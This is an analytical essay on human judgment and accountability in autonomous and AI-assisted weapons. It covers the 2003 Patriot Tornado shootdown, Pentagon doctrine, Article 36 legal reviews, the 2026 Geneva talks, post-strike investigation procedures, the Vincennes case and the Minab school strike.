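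The inquiry found that the software used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending toward the base fitted them. In the inquiry's view, the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at coalition ground forces during the war. If so, every alert for an anti-radiation missile was false, although a crew could hardly have known that in the first days.

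Two electronic checks that should have protected the Tornado failed. Friendly aircraft carry an identification friend or foe device that automatically answers coded queries. The Tornado's device had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave the crew no warning. The battery's encrypted query was working but got no reply. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery.

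The crew had about a minute to decide, roughly as long as the operator at the imaginary airfield has under the ordinary orders. That was long enough to avoid the accident, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

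The rules of engagement permitted the launch. In a statement to Parliament, Caplin (2004), a junior British defense minister, said the battery misidentified the jet while following its rules for self-defense. The inquiry found that these rules were not robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft from being mistaken for a missile and shot down. A stricter weapons control status might not have helped, because crews may fire in self-defense even under weapons hold, and the wrong symbol gave this crew reason to think they were under attack. An order to fire only at missiles would not have protected the jet either, because the software had classified it as one.

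The Ministry of Defence also notes that the battery was "operating autonomously", which here means without its usual links to headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The crew therefore knew less about friendly flights than headquarters did. The inquiry thought a better picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado.

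An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the failures to holes lining up in slices of Swiss cheese. A review before fielding might have found some of them. Reviewers could have criticized training that left out false alarms. They might also have criticized the broad software criteria, though testers who used missiles from many countries might have liked a classifier that caught them all. Reviewers could not have foreseen that radios would be missing, that codes would not be loaded, or that planners would route returning aircraft without taking enough account of where the Patriot batteries were.

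The Register (2004) reported that the second victim was Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, later studied Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but a summary is public. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought that Patriot had operated with too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the shootdowns, and that troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also criticized the identification systems and the lack of any way to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

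The complaint about autonomy seems reasonable even though the crew that shot down the Tornado decided to launch. The software had classified the target, and the crew had learned to trust it and had little other information. They could have refused to launch, but they had almost nothing to base a refusal on. Calling the launch a human decision is correct but leaves out how much the crew relied on the software.

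Fox News reported that the panel still called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18 percent, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets. This figure excludes the many friendly aircraft that passed Patriot batteries safely, so it can't be used to estimate how often a crew that saw a friendly aircraft would fire at it. A count of shootdowns would also leave out a third aircraft mentioned by Fox News, an American fighter whose pilot bombed a Patriot radar after the system tracked the fighter by mistake.

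The Army asked for the laboratory's study to add evidence on human performance to the official investigation. John Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, returned to the subject in *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had become less optimistic that people could use automated and near-autonomous weapons safely, partly because the role left to them is so hard to prepare for and perform.

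### A doctrine of human monitoring

At the imaginary airfield, a person starts each launch under the ordinary orders, while under the raid orders a person watches and may stop a launch. The April 2026 edition of joint targeting doctrine describes current practice as one in which "a human initiates actions", but it anticipates more use of the second arrangement, with AI acting under human monitoring. According to Bloomberg's account in NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

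The same document warns against moving too far in that direction. It refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed, but it does not supply them. It tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on automation cautions that it can't replace human thinking. Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" in their areas and for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement.

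A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This doesn't contradict the chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about future systems. But the official didn't explain which decisions count as critical. If setting the airfield's raid orders is critical but each launch is not, the commander could truthfully report a human in the loop while the battery fired on its own. The same day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made a broader promise to keep human judgment at the center of "every targeting decision".

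Few people outside the military can check how the doctrine handles these questions because the Pentagon hasn't released it, though it isn't classified. The latest public edition dates from 2018. The Joint Staff says the changes came from several years of work that drew on exercises and wargames, and that the main updates are the AI chapter and the expanded material on civilian harm.

### The case for leaving it to commanders

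The best argument for leaving these settings to commanders is that they know the circumstances. Nobody in Washington can tell in advance whether an airfield will face one missile or 30, or how many friendly aircraft will be in the air. If the department required operators to take 60 seconds over every launch, crews would lose the chance for a second shot in a raid. If it always allowed five seconds, it would needlessly put friendly pilots at risk on quiet days.

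The Tornado inquiry lends some support to this view. The software criteria were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and someone who knew what Iraq had could have narrowed them. Project Agincourt goes further. According to MeriTalk, its leaders want combatant commanders to have more freedom to choose systems for their theaters, because the Pacific and Europe may need different mixes.

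Defenders of delegation also argue that commanders are accountable for the results. The targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible, and the White House's June memorandum refers to an unbroken chain of command and accountability. But the memorandum's explicit statement that commanders "remain responsible and accountable" is about civil liberties and privacy, so it is weak support for a claim about the use of force.

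Both arguments are reasonable, but the Patriot case shows a problem with each. The crew who made the decision knew less about the circumstances than their headquarters did, because their radios hadn't arrived. Delegating authority to a battery that has lost its data link gives the decision to the people with the least information. The chain of command as a whole may know the circumstances even when the person who has to decide does not, so it matters who knew what at the time.

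The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence by the crew, and the military charged and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That may well have been fair to the crew, who did what the Army had taught them. But the British inquiry traced the accident largely to decisions by other people, including those who wrote the rules of engagement, planned the flight routes and sent a battery to war without its communications equipment. If responsibility moves up the chain of command when a crew has followed orders, someone has to examine the orders and the people who gave them.

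### What it would take to hold them to it

Now suppose the imaginary airfield's commander leaves the raid orders in force for six weeks after the threat has passed and friendly planes have started flying again. The battery shoots down four drones and hits nothing friendly. The results are good, and a superior who looked only at results would have no reason to ask whether five seconds was still enough. To judge whether the commander made a sensible decision about human judgment, that superior would need to know:

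- the mode, the weapons control status and the holder of engagement authority at each launch;
- who issued those orders, why, and when they were supposed to end;
- how many targets each operator was handling, and how long the operator had been on shift;
- when the alert appeared, and whether the operator approved it, cancelled it or did nothing;
- what the operator could see, and what headquarters knew but hadn't passed on.

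The British inquiry established many of these facts about the Tornado from the aircraft's data recorder and wreckage and from statements by British and American witnesses. It credited the US Army's cooperation with making an accurate picture possible. Investigators made that effort because two people had died. For the airfield's four drones, much of the information would probably exist in order messages, shift rosters and the battery's logs, but the directive would not require anyone to compile it or keep it for long.

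The commander's reasons are the item most likely to be missing. If the commander had written that the crew needed time for a second shot, a superior could do the arithmetic and ask why the limit wasn't 35 seconds. If the commander had written that intelligence expected 30 missiles at once, a five-second limit might be easy to defend, and it would be clear when to cancel the orders. Without a note, the superior can't tell whether the commander chose the limit deliberately or kept a default that nobody questioned.

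The airfield's commander made one decision before the raid and could have explained it in two sentences. Commanders could fairly object that they can't stop in combat to fill out a form for every missile.

Congress may require some of these records. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a duty that covers what people do as well as what weapons allow. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final version, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its prospects uncertain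 after the midterm elections.

The repository could capture cases such as the American fighter that a Patriot system tracked by mistake in 2003. It might never include the airfield's six weeks of raid orders, because nothing failed or happened unexpectedly. The records of target selection would be more useful for investigating the software than the people using it. Investigators of the Tornado's loss could have used them to learn why the jet appeared as a missile, but would have had to look elsewhere to learn that the crew's radios were still in transit.

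## The same division in law: reviewing a weapon and judging an attack

The law of war also separates reviewing a weapon from judging an attack. Two articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, impose these duties on different people at different times.

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" violate the protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The article does not specify who should carry out this legal review or require the state to publish the result.

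Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilians or civilian objects, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attack has to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

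When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, and that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them. Anyone judging an attack therefore has to find out what the commander knew that day, which a weapons review done years earlier could not include.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974. A completed legal review is one of the criteria for the senior officials' approval. Under the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, lawyers ask whether the weapon would cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a banned class.

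### Normal use and possible misuse

The committee that drafted Article 36 reported that a state has to analyze a weapon's "normal or expected use" and need not foresee every misuse. Without that limit, "in some circumstances" would cover every weapon, since anyone can shoot a civilian with a rifle. The 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also ties the review to the normal use the state anticipates when it evaluates the weapon.

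The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006) explains that lawyers can't assess a weapon apart from how troops are expected to use it, so the same weapon might pass for one use and fail for another. Commanders usually apply rules such as proportionality case by case, but the guide says reviewers should still consider whether troops could use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable situations. Its example is a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which would be hard to use lawfully against a target surrounded by civilians. The guide recommends that reviewers attach conditions to their approval and that armed forces put these into the rules of engagement or operating procedures.

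Suppose the Army tells its lawyers that troops will launch the imaginary loitering munition at tanks in the desert, in boxes of up to four square kilometers. The lawyers can assess and approve that use, but they have not assessed the wide-area company's use of the same munition in a box of 120 square kilometers.

"Normal use" is also a prediction, and it can be wrong. If most of the brigade began to use the munition as the wide-area company does, that would become its normal use, and the lawyers would have approved a use that was no longer the normal one. The lawyers could correct this only if someone told them how large the boxes had become.

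### When software does part of the checking

With a rifle, the division between the two articles is clear. The reviewers check whether it shoots straight and whether its bullets cause superfluous injury, and the soldier checks whom it is aimed at. The division is less clear for the imaginary munition. On the map setting, a person verifies before launch that there are enemy tanks in the area, and the software verifies in the last seconds that the object below is a tank. The software therefore does some of the verification that Article 57 requires of people.

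The duty to stop an attack fits even more awkwardly. The treaty requires this if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, but does not specify to whom. A munition with no radio link cannot send anyone information after launch, so only its software could detect that the supposed tank is an excavator and break off the attack.

A commander in the field can't examine the software, so if nobody assesses its share of the work before fielding, probably nobody will. This is a strong reason for the legal review to cover it. Reviewers can measure how often the software confuses excavators with tanks, but they can't determine in advance whether harm to the people beside a tank would be excessive, because that depends on who is there and how much destroying the tank matters to the battle.

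Even the part that can be measured depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose testers find that the software recognizes 95 percent of tanks and wrongly marks 1 percent of tractors and excavators as tanks. The brigade is considering two areas for the attack, one in the desert and one in a farming valley.

| | Desert | Farming valley |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks in the box | 20 | 2 |
| Tractors and excavators in the box | 1 | 100 |
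| Tanks the software would mark, on average | 19 | 1.9 |
| Civilian vehicles it would mark, on average | 0.01 | 1 |
| Civilian share of marked objects | 0.05% | 34% |

The weapon and its error rates are the same in both places, but in the valley about a third of the objects it would mark are civilian. Reviewers who knew the error rates exactly still couldn't tell whether an attack would be reckless, but a commander who also had a recent count of vehicles could work it out in a minute.

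The lawyers could also turn the error rates into a condition of use. If they wanted no more than one marked object in 100 to be civilian, they could allow the map setting only where there are slightly fewer tractors and excavators than tanks. The law of war contains no such percentage, and this one would ignore people on foot, so it could only be a minimum requirement. It would also work only if somebody counted the vehicles before each launch.

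### Widening the review, attaching conditions or leaving it alone

Scholars disagree about how legal reviews should respond to this. Traditionally, reviewers apply the rules on weapons and leave the rules on targeting to commanders. Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argue in *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) that reviewers also need to consider targeting law when a weapon performs functions regulated by that law.

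That seems right for functions that testers can measure. But commanders might think the lawyers have done the verification for them. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people deferred to an AI slightly more when they believed it was well tested, and a legal opinion that the software "can distinguish" tanks from civilian vehicles might have a similar effect. A wider review should therefore state how often the software errs and where its errors would be unacceptable.

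*Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), interprets Article 36 as a duty to prevent the use of weapons that would be unlawful in all circumstances and to restrict the use of those that would be unlawful in some. On this reading, the review of a weapon in the second group should produce a list of restrictions rather than a simple yes or no. The paper also warns that autonomy makes reviews more technically demanding.

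A conditional approval connects the two articles better than an unconditional one. The lawyers would tell the commander that the munition is lawful in daylight, away from farmland and with imagery less than an hour old. But conditions work only if units follow them, and the habitual company might not.

Others would keep the two questions apart. In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher distinguish weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of lawful weapons, and find no reason to put autonomous weapons in the first group. The *Law of War Manual* supports keeping responsibility with people, because it says the law of war imposes obligations on persons and not on weapons. This approach prevents anyone from blaming the software. But a commander can be legally responsible for verifying a target with no way to know how well the weapon will perform. Someone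 still has to test the software and tell the commander the results, whether or not that counts as part of the legal review.

Recent work has moved toward linking reviews to purchasing and to concrete situations. A SIPRI report co-written by Netta Goussac, which SIPRI presented in Geneva in March 2026, examines how states can use military procurement to carry out their legal obligations on AI. States conduct their legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact during procurement, according to an event notice from UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office. At that stage, a lawyer who thinks operators need to see the whole box can still get the screen changed.

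UNODA also lists a field manual from the United Nations disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, which sets out realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions for each. Reviewers can't assess the munition in every valley where it might fly, but they could use scenarios like these to assess it in a farming valley, a desert and a port, and compare the results. A commander would then have to recognize which of these places the real one resembled.

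### Australia's layers and Britain's directive

Two governments have set out approaches that cover both the weapon and its use. In 2019, Australia gave the expert group in Geneva a working paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It presents control over the use of force as a series of layers, including the law, design, testing, the Article 36 review, training, rules of engagement and the targeting process. No single layer has to provide all the control. A weakness that testers can't remove might be manageable through training or a rule about where to use the weapon.

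This resembles Ekelhof's account of control as distributed across a military organization. Both are attractive because they explain how the imaginary munition's map setting could be under human control even though nobody picks the tank. But each layer can also give the others an excuse not to check. The commander who approves by habit may assume that the brigade has checked the coordinates, the brigade may assume that he will look at the footage, and both may assume that the lawyers would have stopped a dangerous weapon.

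After an attack, Australia's forces rely mainly on their usual procedures of assessing the results of strikes and investigating when something seems to have gone wrong. Neither would necessarily show whether the person who activated a weapon had thought about the attack, particularly if the strike hit a tank and nobody complained.

Britain's approach is more recent and covers all military AI, not only weapons. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, turns the ministry's ethical principles into instructions for the teams that develop, buy and use AI. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and update the assessments throughout the system's life. Weapons still undergo Article 36 reviews as well.

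JSP 936 therefore requires more than a single approval. Teams have to monitor AI in service and reconsider its risks when the system or its use changes. This monitoring should catch the munition's software if it began to mark buses as tanks, but it would reveal that operators had stopped looking at the screen only if someone had decided to measure that. Australia puts more emphasis than Britain on the chain of people around each use of force. Neither country's document sets up a routine check of how much judgment people exercised in ordinary attacks.

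### The text agreed in Geneva

Government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to try to agree on elements of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They formally adopted their report on 4 September 2026, although the session ended in the early hours of the next day. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week. In an automatic transcript of his presentation, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he listed a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility.

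The description depends on what a weapon can do. On the last evening, In den Bosch said for the record that it does not depend on the purpose for which a system was designed, and that the experts had considered but not adopted proposals to make it do so (United Nations transcript). A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore seem to qualify even if its users' doctrine keeps an operator in charge. In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. This is close to the American distinction, and under it a weapon sent to attack "any tank in this box" would count as autonomous.

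Lundgren and Wood think the agreed description is far too broad. It covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and an interceptor built only to destroy missiles could do that if the debris fell on a town.

The draft under discussion that evening also referred to legal reviews. Türkiye, which has not ratified Additional Protocol I, said each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. It also said that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. Türkiye held that one of the draft's measures on control did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorized beforehand. This was one state's interpretation, which the chair agreed to put on the record, but it shows how an army could accept the text and keep the munition's map setting.

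A change of wording a day earlier made the same distinction between having the capacity for judgment and exercising it. In den Bosch told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, so his revised draft would instead ensure that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood". His explanation is in another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The adopted report kept this requirement. Reviewers can check that an operator is able to understand a weapon's likely effects, but the text does not require that the operator who launches it actually understands them.

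Late deletions from the draft affected both the review and the attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reviewers could test for predictability and reliability before fielding, and investigators would rely on traceability to reconstruct an attack. In a working paper for the September session, ICRC (2026) had argued that the draft's requirements on the last four, together with a ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

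The reported removal of the provision that a person should check AI-selected targets is the deletion that matters most for individual attacks, but also the least certain. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes the provision without any limit, while Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* says it covered only "certain" targets. Both retell the Washington Post's article, which relied on three anonymous people, so neither independently confirms its account. Segye Ilbo reports that the US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the United Nations did not answer the Post's questions.

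Human Rights Watch does not list this clause among the deletions, and it says the adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. The two accounts are compatible, because negotiators could have kept the general requirement and dropped a particular step. Before the September session, the draft's paragraph on human judgment and control included four specific measures for putting it into practice, according to the ICRC. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought "many partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute.

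If the Post's sources are right, a state that followed the missing clause could not have used the map setting against any target the clause covered, because nobody could review a target that the imaginary munition finds after launch without a radio link. For other weapons, the clause would have required a person to look at the target in each attack, and investigators could have asked what that person saw. Without the clause, investigators may have only the activation decision to examine. The text was never binding, though, so even the full version would not have obliged any army to change its procedures.

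### Two more years of talks

The convention's review conference considered the experts' report and ended early on 21 November 2026 with a new mandate for the experts to work through 2027 and 2028. They will continue developing an instrument on how international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies to autonomous weapons, and will recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

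The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". A majority of countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what a large majority wants. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favor of a treaty at the conference. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating binding rules immediately, but the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", Anews reported.

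The experts can still bring back the provisions they dropped. When In den Bosch removed one disputed paragraph from the September draft, he said it might become part of future negotiations. Russia has already indicated what it would accept in a provision on attacks. Its delegate said at the preparatory meeting in September that human control is an important element in complying with the law, but that states should decide for themselves what forms it takes.

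## What is examined now after a weapon has been used

If states may decide what form human control takes, as Russia proposes, the best evidence of whether people exercised that control will usually come from each state's own checks after an attack. The United States has five main procedures for examining a use of force afterward. None was designed for autonomous weapons, but all five could apply to the imaginary loitering munition once a unit had fired it.

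| Procedure | What triggers it | What it asks | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | A strike on a target | Did the weapon hit, how much damage did it do, and should forces strike again? | Targeting and intelligence staff, and the commander |
| After-action review | A unit leader's decision, usually after training or a mission | What did the unit plan, what happened, why, and what should it do differently? | Mostly the unit itself |
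| Law-of-war incident report | Credible information about a possible violation | Might someone have broken the law of war? | The chain of command and senior officials in Washington |
| Administrative investigation | A commander's order | Whatever the order asks, often who did what and why | The commander who ordered it, and sometimes the public, with parts blacked out |
| Civilian harm assessment | A report or other sign of harm to civilians | Did American forces probably cause the harm? | The command, the department and, in summary, Congress and the public |

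### What each procedure can find

Battle damage assessment is the check that comes closest to being done after every strike, although forces in a fast battle may lack the time or sensors to do it well. Analysts use drone video, satellite images and other intelligence to estimate the physical damage, then whether the target still works, and then how its loss affects the larger system. A related check covers how well the weapon performed. After a strike with the munition, an analyst might record that the tank was destroyed and the warhead worked, or might notice that the wreck is an excavator, which could trigger another procedure. But analysts can't tell from a burnt-out tank whether the operator studied the footage before launching.

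Of the five, only the after-action review might ordinarily cover what the operator knew and considered in an uneventful attack. Participants discuss the mission, and the Army encourages them to speak frankly by keeping blame out of the discussion. The careful company might spend ten minutes on why it redrew a box. But leaders choose the subjects, and no rule requires them to ask about judgment. In the company that approves requests by habit, the commander would lead the review of his own approvals. The notes, if anyone takes them, usually stay with the unit. Sending them to headquarters would give superiors more to examine, but it would also give soldiers a reason to stop admitting mistakes.

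The duty to report possible violations of the law of war comes from Directive 2311.01, issued in 2020, which the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, cites as department policy. In 2021 the inspector general found that Central Command and Special Operations Command handled allegations in ways that did not match that policy. The duty also applies only when somebody suspects a violation. A commander who approves 40 attacks without opening the footage may have neglected the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the targets, but if all 40 hit tanks, nobody is likely to allege a violation.

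An administrative investigation can go furthest into what people knew. Under Army Regulation 15-6, a commander appoints an officer to collect documents, take statements and make findings based on the weight of the evidence. The appointment order sets the questions, so a commander could ask what an operator considered before an attack even if it went well. But an investigation can take several people weeks, so commanders tend to order one only when someone has died, a unit has lost expensive equipment or the press has started asking questions.

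Civilian harm assessments follow Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the department's specialists recommend that staff look for signs of harm themselves, establish the facts and apply a "more likely than not" standard. The center also taught assessors how to tell whether a mistaken identification had caused the harm. That question is close to one about the operator's judgment, but assessors consider it only if they suspect that civilians were harmed.

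### In force, but short of staff

All five procedures appear to remain in force in late 2026. In April the Joint Staff revised the targeting doctrine that covers damage assessment. Commanders are still ordering investigations, and the Pentagon has not announced an end to after-action reviews or the reporting of violations. Of the five, Instruction 3000.17 has come closest to disappearing.

In February 2025 the Army's leadership proposed eliminating it. The DoD Inspector General found that Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, and the under secretary for policy expected to finish a review of the department's policy by the end of the year. Federal law requires the department to have and follow a civilian casualty policy, so Hegseth could not abolish the instruction without replacing it.

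Meanwhile the department has lost most of the people who carried it out. The center's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, and work stopped on a database that would have stored reports of harm in a standard form. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Hegseth that it needed at least nine of its 16 civilian harm staff. It had one when the war with Iran began, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). In April 2026 the policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting the program with 70 full-time people, compared with nearly 200 at one time. The United States and the Netherlands founded an international group on civilian harm in 2023, but no American delegation was due to attend a meeting of the group at NATO headquarters, according to ProPublica's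 *Empty Seat*.

Records were incomplete even before the cuts. In 2021 the inspector general found that Central Command and its subordinate commands had followed the rules for planning and carrying out strikes. The inspector general also found that their paperwork on civilian casualties was too inconsistent for Central Command to show that the subordinate commands had followed policy on them.

A large war would make it harder still to examine individual attacks. The center commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the government, on how to assess civilian harm in such a war. According to the Department of War, the study found that commanders may need "macro-level" assessments instead of the inquiries into single incidents that were common in counterterrorism. That might be the only practical way to estimate harm when forces strike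 hundreds of targets a day. But an estimate for a region or a month of fighting would not show what a particular operator knew.

### After an uneventful attack

Each of the three invented companies has destroyed six tanks and harmed no civilians. Analysts would record six destroyed tanks for each. Nobody would have a casualty or a violation to report, and no commander would have an obvious reason to order an investigation. The companies' after-action reviews might differ, but headquarters would probably never see them.

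Battle damage assessment checks whether the weapon hit its target, and the other three formal procedures usually start with a sign of harm or wrongdoing. No procedure requires anyone to ask what the operator knew and considered after an uneventful attack.

Investigators have good reason to spend their time on attacks that went wrong, because those attacks have victims and are more likely to involve careless decisions. But they give a distorted picture of how people usually decide. Suppose a brigade receives 1,000 requests to launch, and its commanders review half of them properly and approve the other half by habit. One request in 50 is bad in each half, and a proper review catches nine bad requests out of ten. The approvals by habit lead to ten bad attacks, and the careful approvals lead to one. If investigators learn of all 11, they will find ten cases of approval by habit and never see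 the other 490.

Commanders looked at the footage half the time, but senior officers could wrongly conclude otherwise. They could decide from the 11 bad attacks out of almost 1,000 that about 99 percent of approvals involve sound judgment, or from the files on those 11 that commanders almost never look at the footage. The picture would be even less accurate if investigators heard about only some of the bad attacks, as they probably would in a remote area.

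### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

When a disaster does lead to an investigation, investigators can sometimes compare what people said with what their equipment recorded. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian military aircraft also used the Bandar Abbas airport, and the crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. They radioed warnings, got no answer and fired two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff. All 290 people on board died.

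The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radar, computers and missiles. The captain, Will Rogers, authorized the launch, so Aegis did not make the decision to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. Several people who were in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship, told him that the aircraft had been descending and speeding up as it approached, as an attacking fighter might. One report had put it at 7,800 feet and about 450 knots.

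The ship's data tapes contradicted them. The airliner had climbed steadily from takeoff and was at about 12,000 feet and 380 knots when the missiles left the ship. Data from a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, supported the tapes.

Several trained people gave similar but wrong accounts of the aircraft's flight. Fogarty did not conclude that the witnesses had made them up. Their agreement was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, since many had been listening to the same reports over their headsets. Without recorded data, investigators would have found it much harder to reject their accounts. One case can't show how often operators misremember or misread their instruments, but it does show that investigators shouldn't rely on testimony for a fact that a machine could have recorded.

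The tapes recorded only what the radar measured, though, so Fogarty had to ask the crew what they had believed. If Rogers believed that a fighter was diving toward his ship, his decision made sense, and Fogarty concluded that he had acted reasonably on the information he received. An officer had also told Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge this. That exchange, which radar data could not have captured, is direct evidence of what he had the chance to consider.

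The tapes also could not show why people reported a descent while the system was recording a climb. An operator had earlier reported a transponder code associated with Iranian military aircraft, which probably came from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty thought that once crew members expected an F-14, stress led some of them to unconsciously distort the data to fit, an effect he called "scenario fulfillment".

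Later analysts proposed a different explanation. During the encounter, the system gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. Someone who looked up the old number would have read out correct figures for the wrong plane. Both explanations could be partly true, but they have different remedies. The Navy could train crews to question their expectations under stress, or stop the system from reusing track numbers so soon.

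The screens also made it hard to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The large displays did not show altitude, and the small readout gave only a number, so an operator had to compare successive numbers during a gun battle. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to put this information on the large displays. Testers could have found the display problem before the ship sailed by asking crews under pressure whether a given track was going up or down.

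If the aircraft had been an F-14 on its way to attack, climbing as the airliner was, the crew could have misreported its altitude in the same way, and the Navy would have considered the shootdown a success. With no one killed by mistake, the Navy would have had little reason to compare the crew's reports with the tapes. It would probably have missed the misreading, and perhaps the problem with the displays too. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 likewise led investigators to weaknesses in training and software that earlier, uneventful alerts had not exposed.

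### A school in Minab

A 2026 American inquiry raises the same problem on a larger scale. On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Software was used in preparing the attack, but people chose the target, so it was not an attack by an autonomous weapon.

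Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the newspaper that many smaller failures had led to the strike. The intelligence was out of date, the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to check targets, and the remaining civilian protection staff never reviewed the site. Investigators also blamed overreliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which retells a Bloomberg report, some Central Command staff expected Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and Bloomberg found no evidence that the software itself was at fault.

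This question matters for human judgment because it concerns what people assumed the machine would check for them. The answer probably applies to more than one school. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff prepared many of them on the same compressed schedule, perhaps with the same assumption about Maven. An officer who never checked the date of an image of a missile depot made the same mistake as one who never checked the image of the school, but the site was still a depot when it was struck. Investigators can't know how many such mistakes there were unless they reviewed the other target files.

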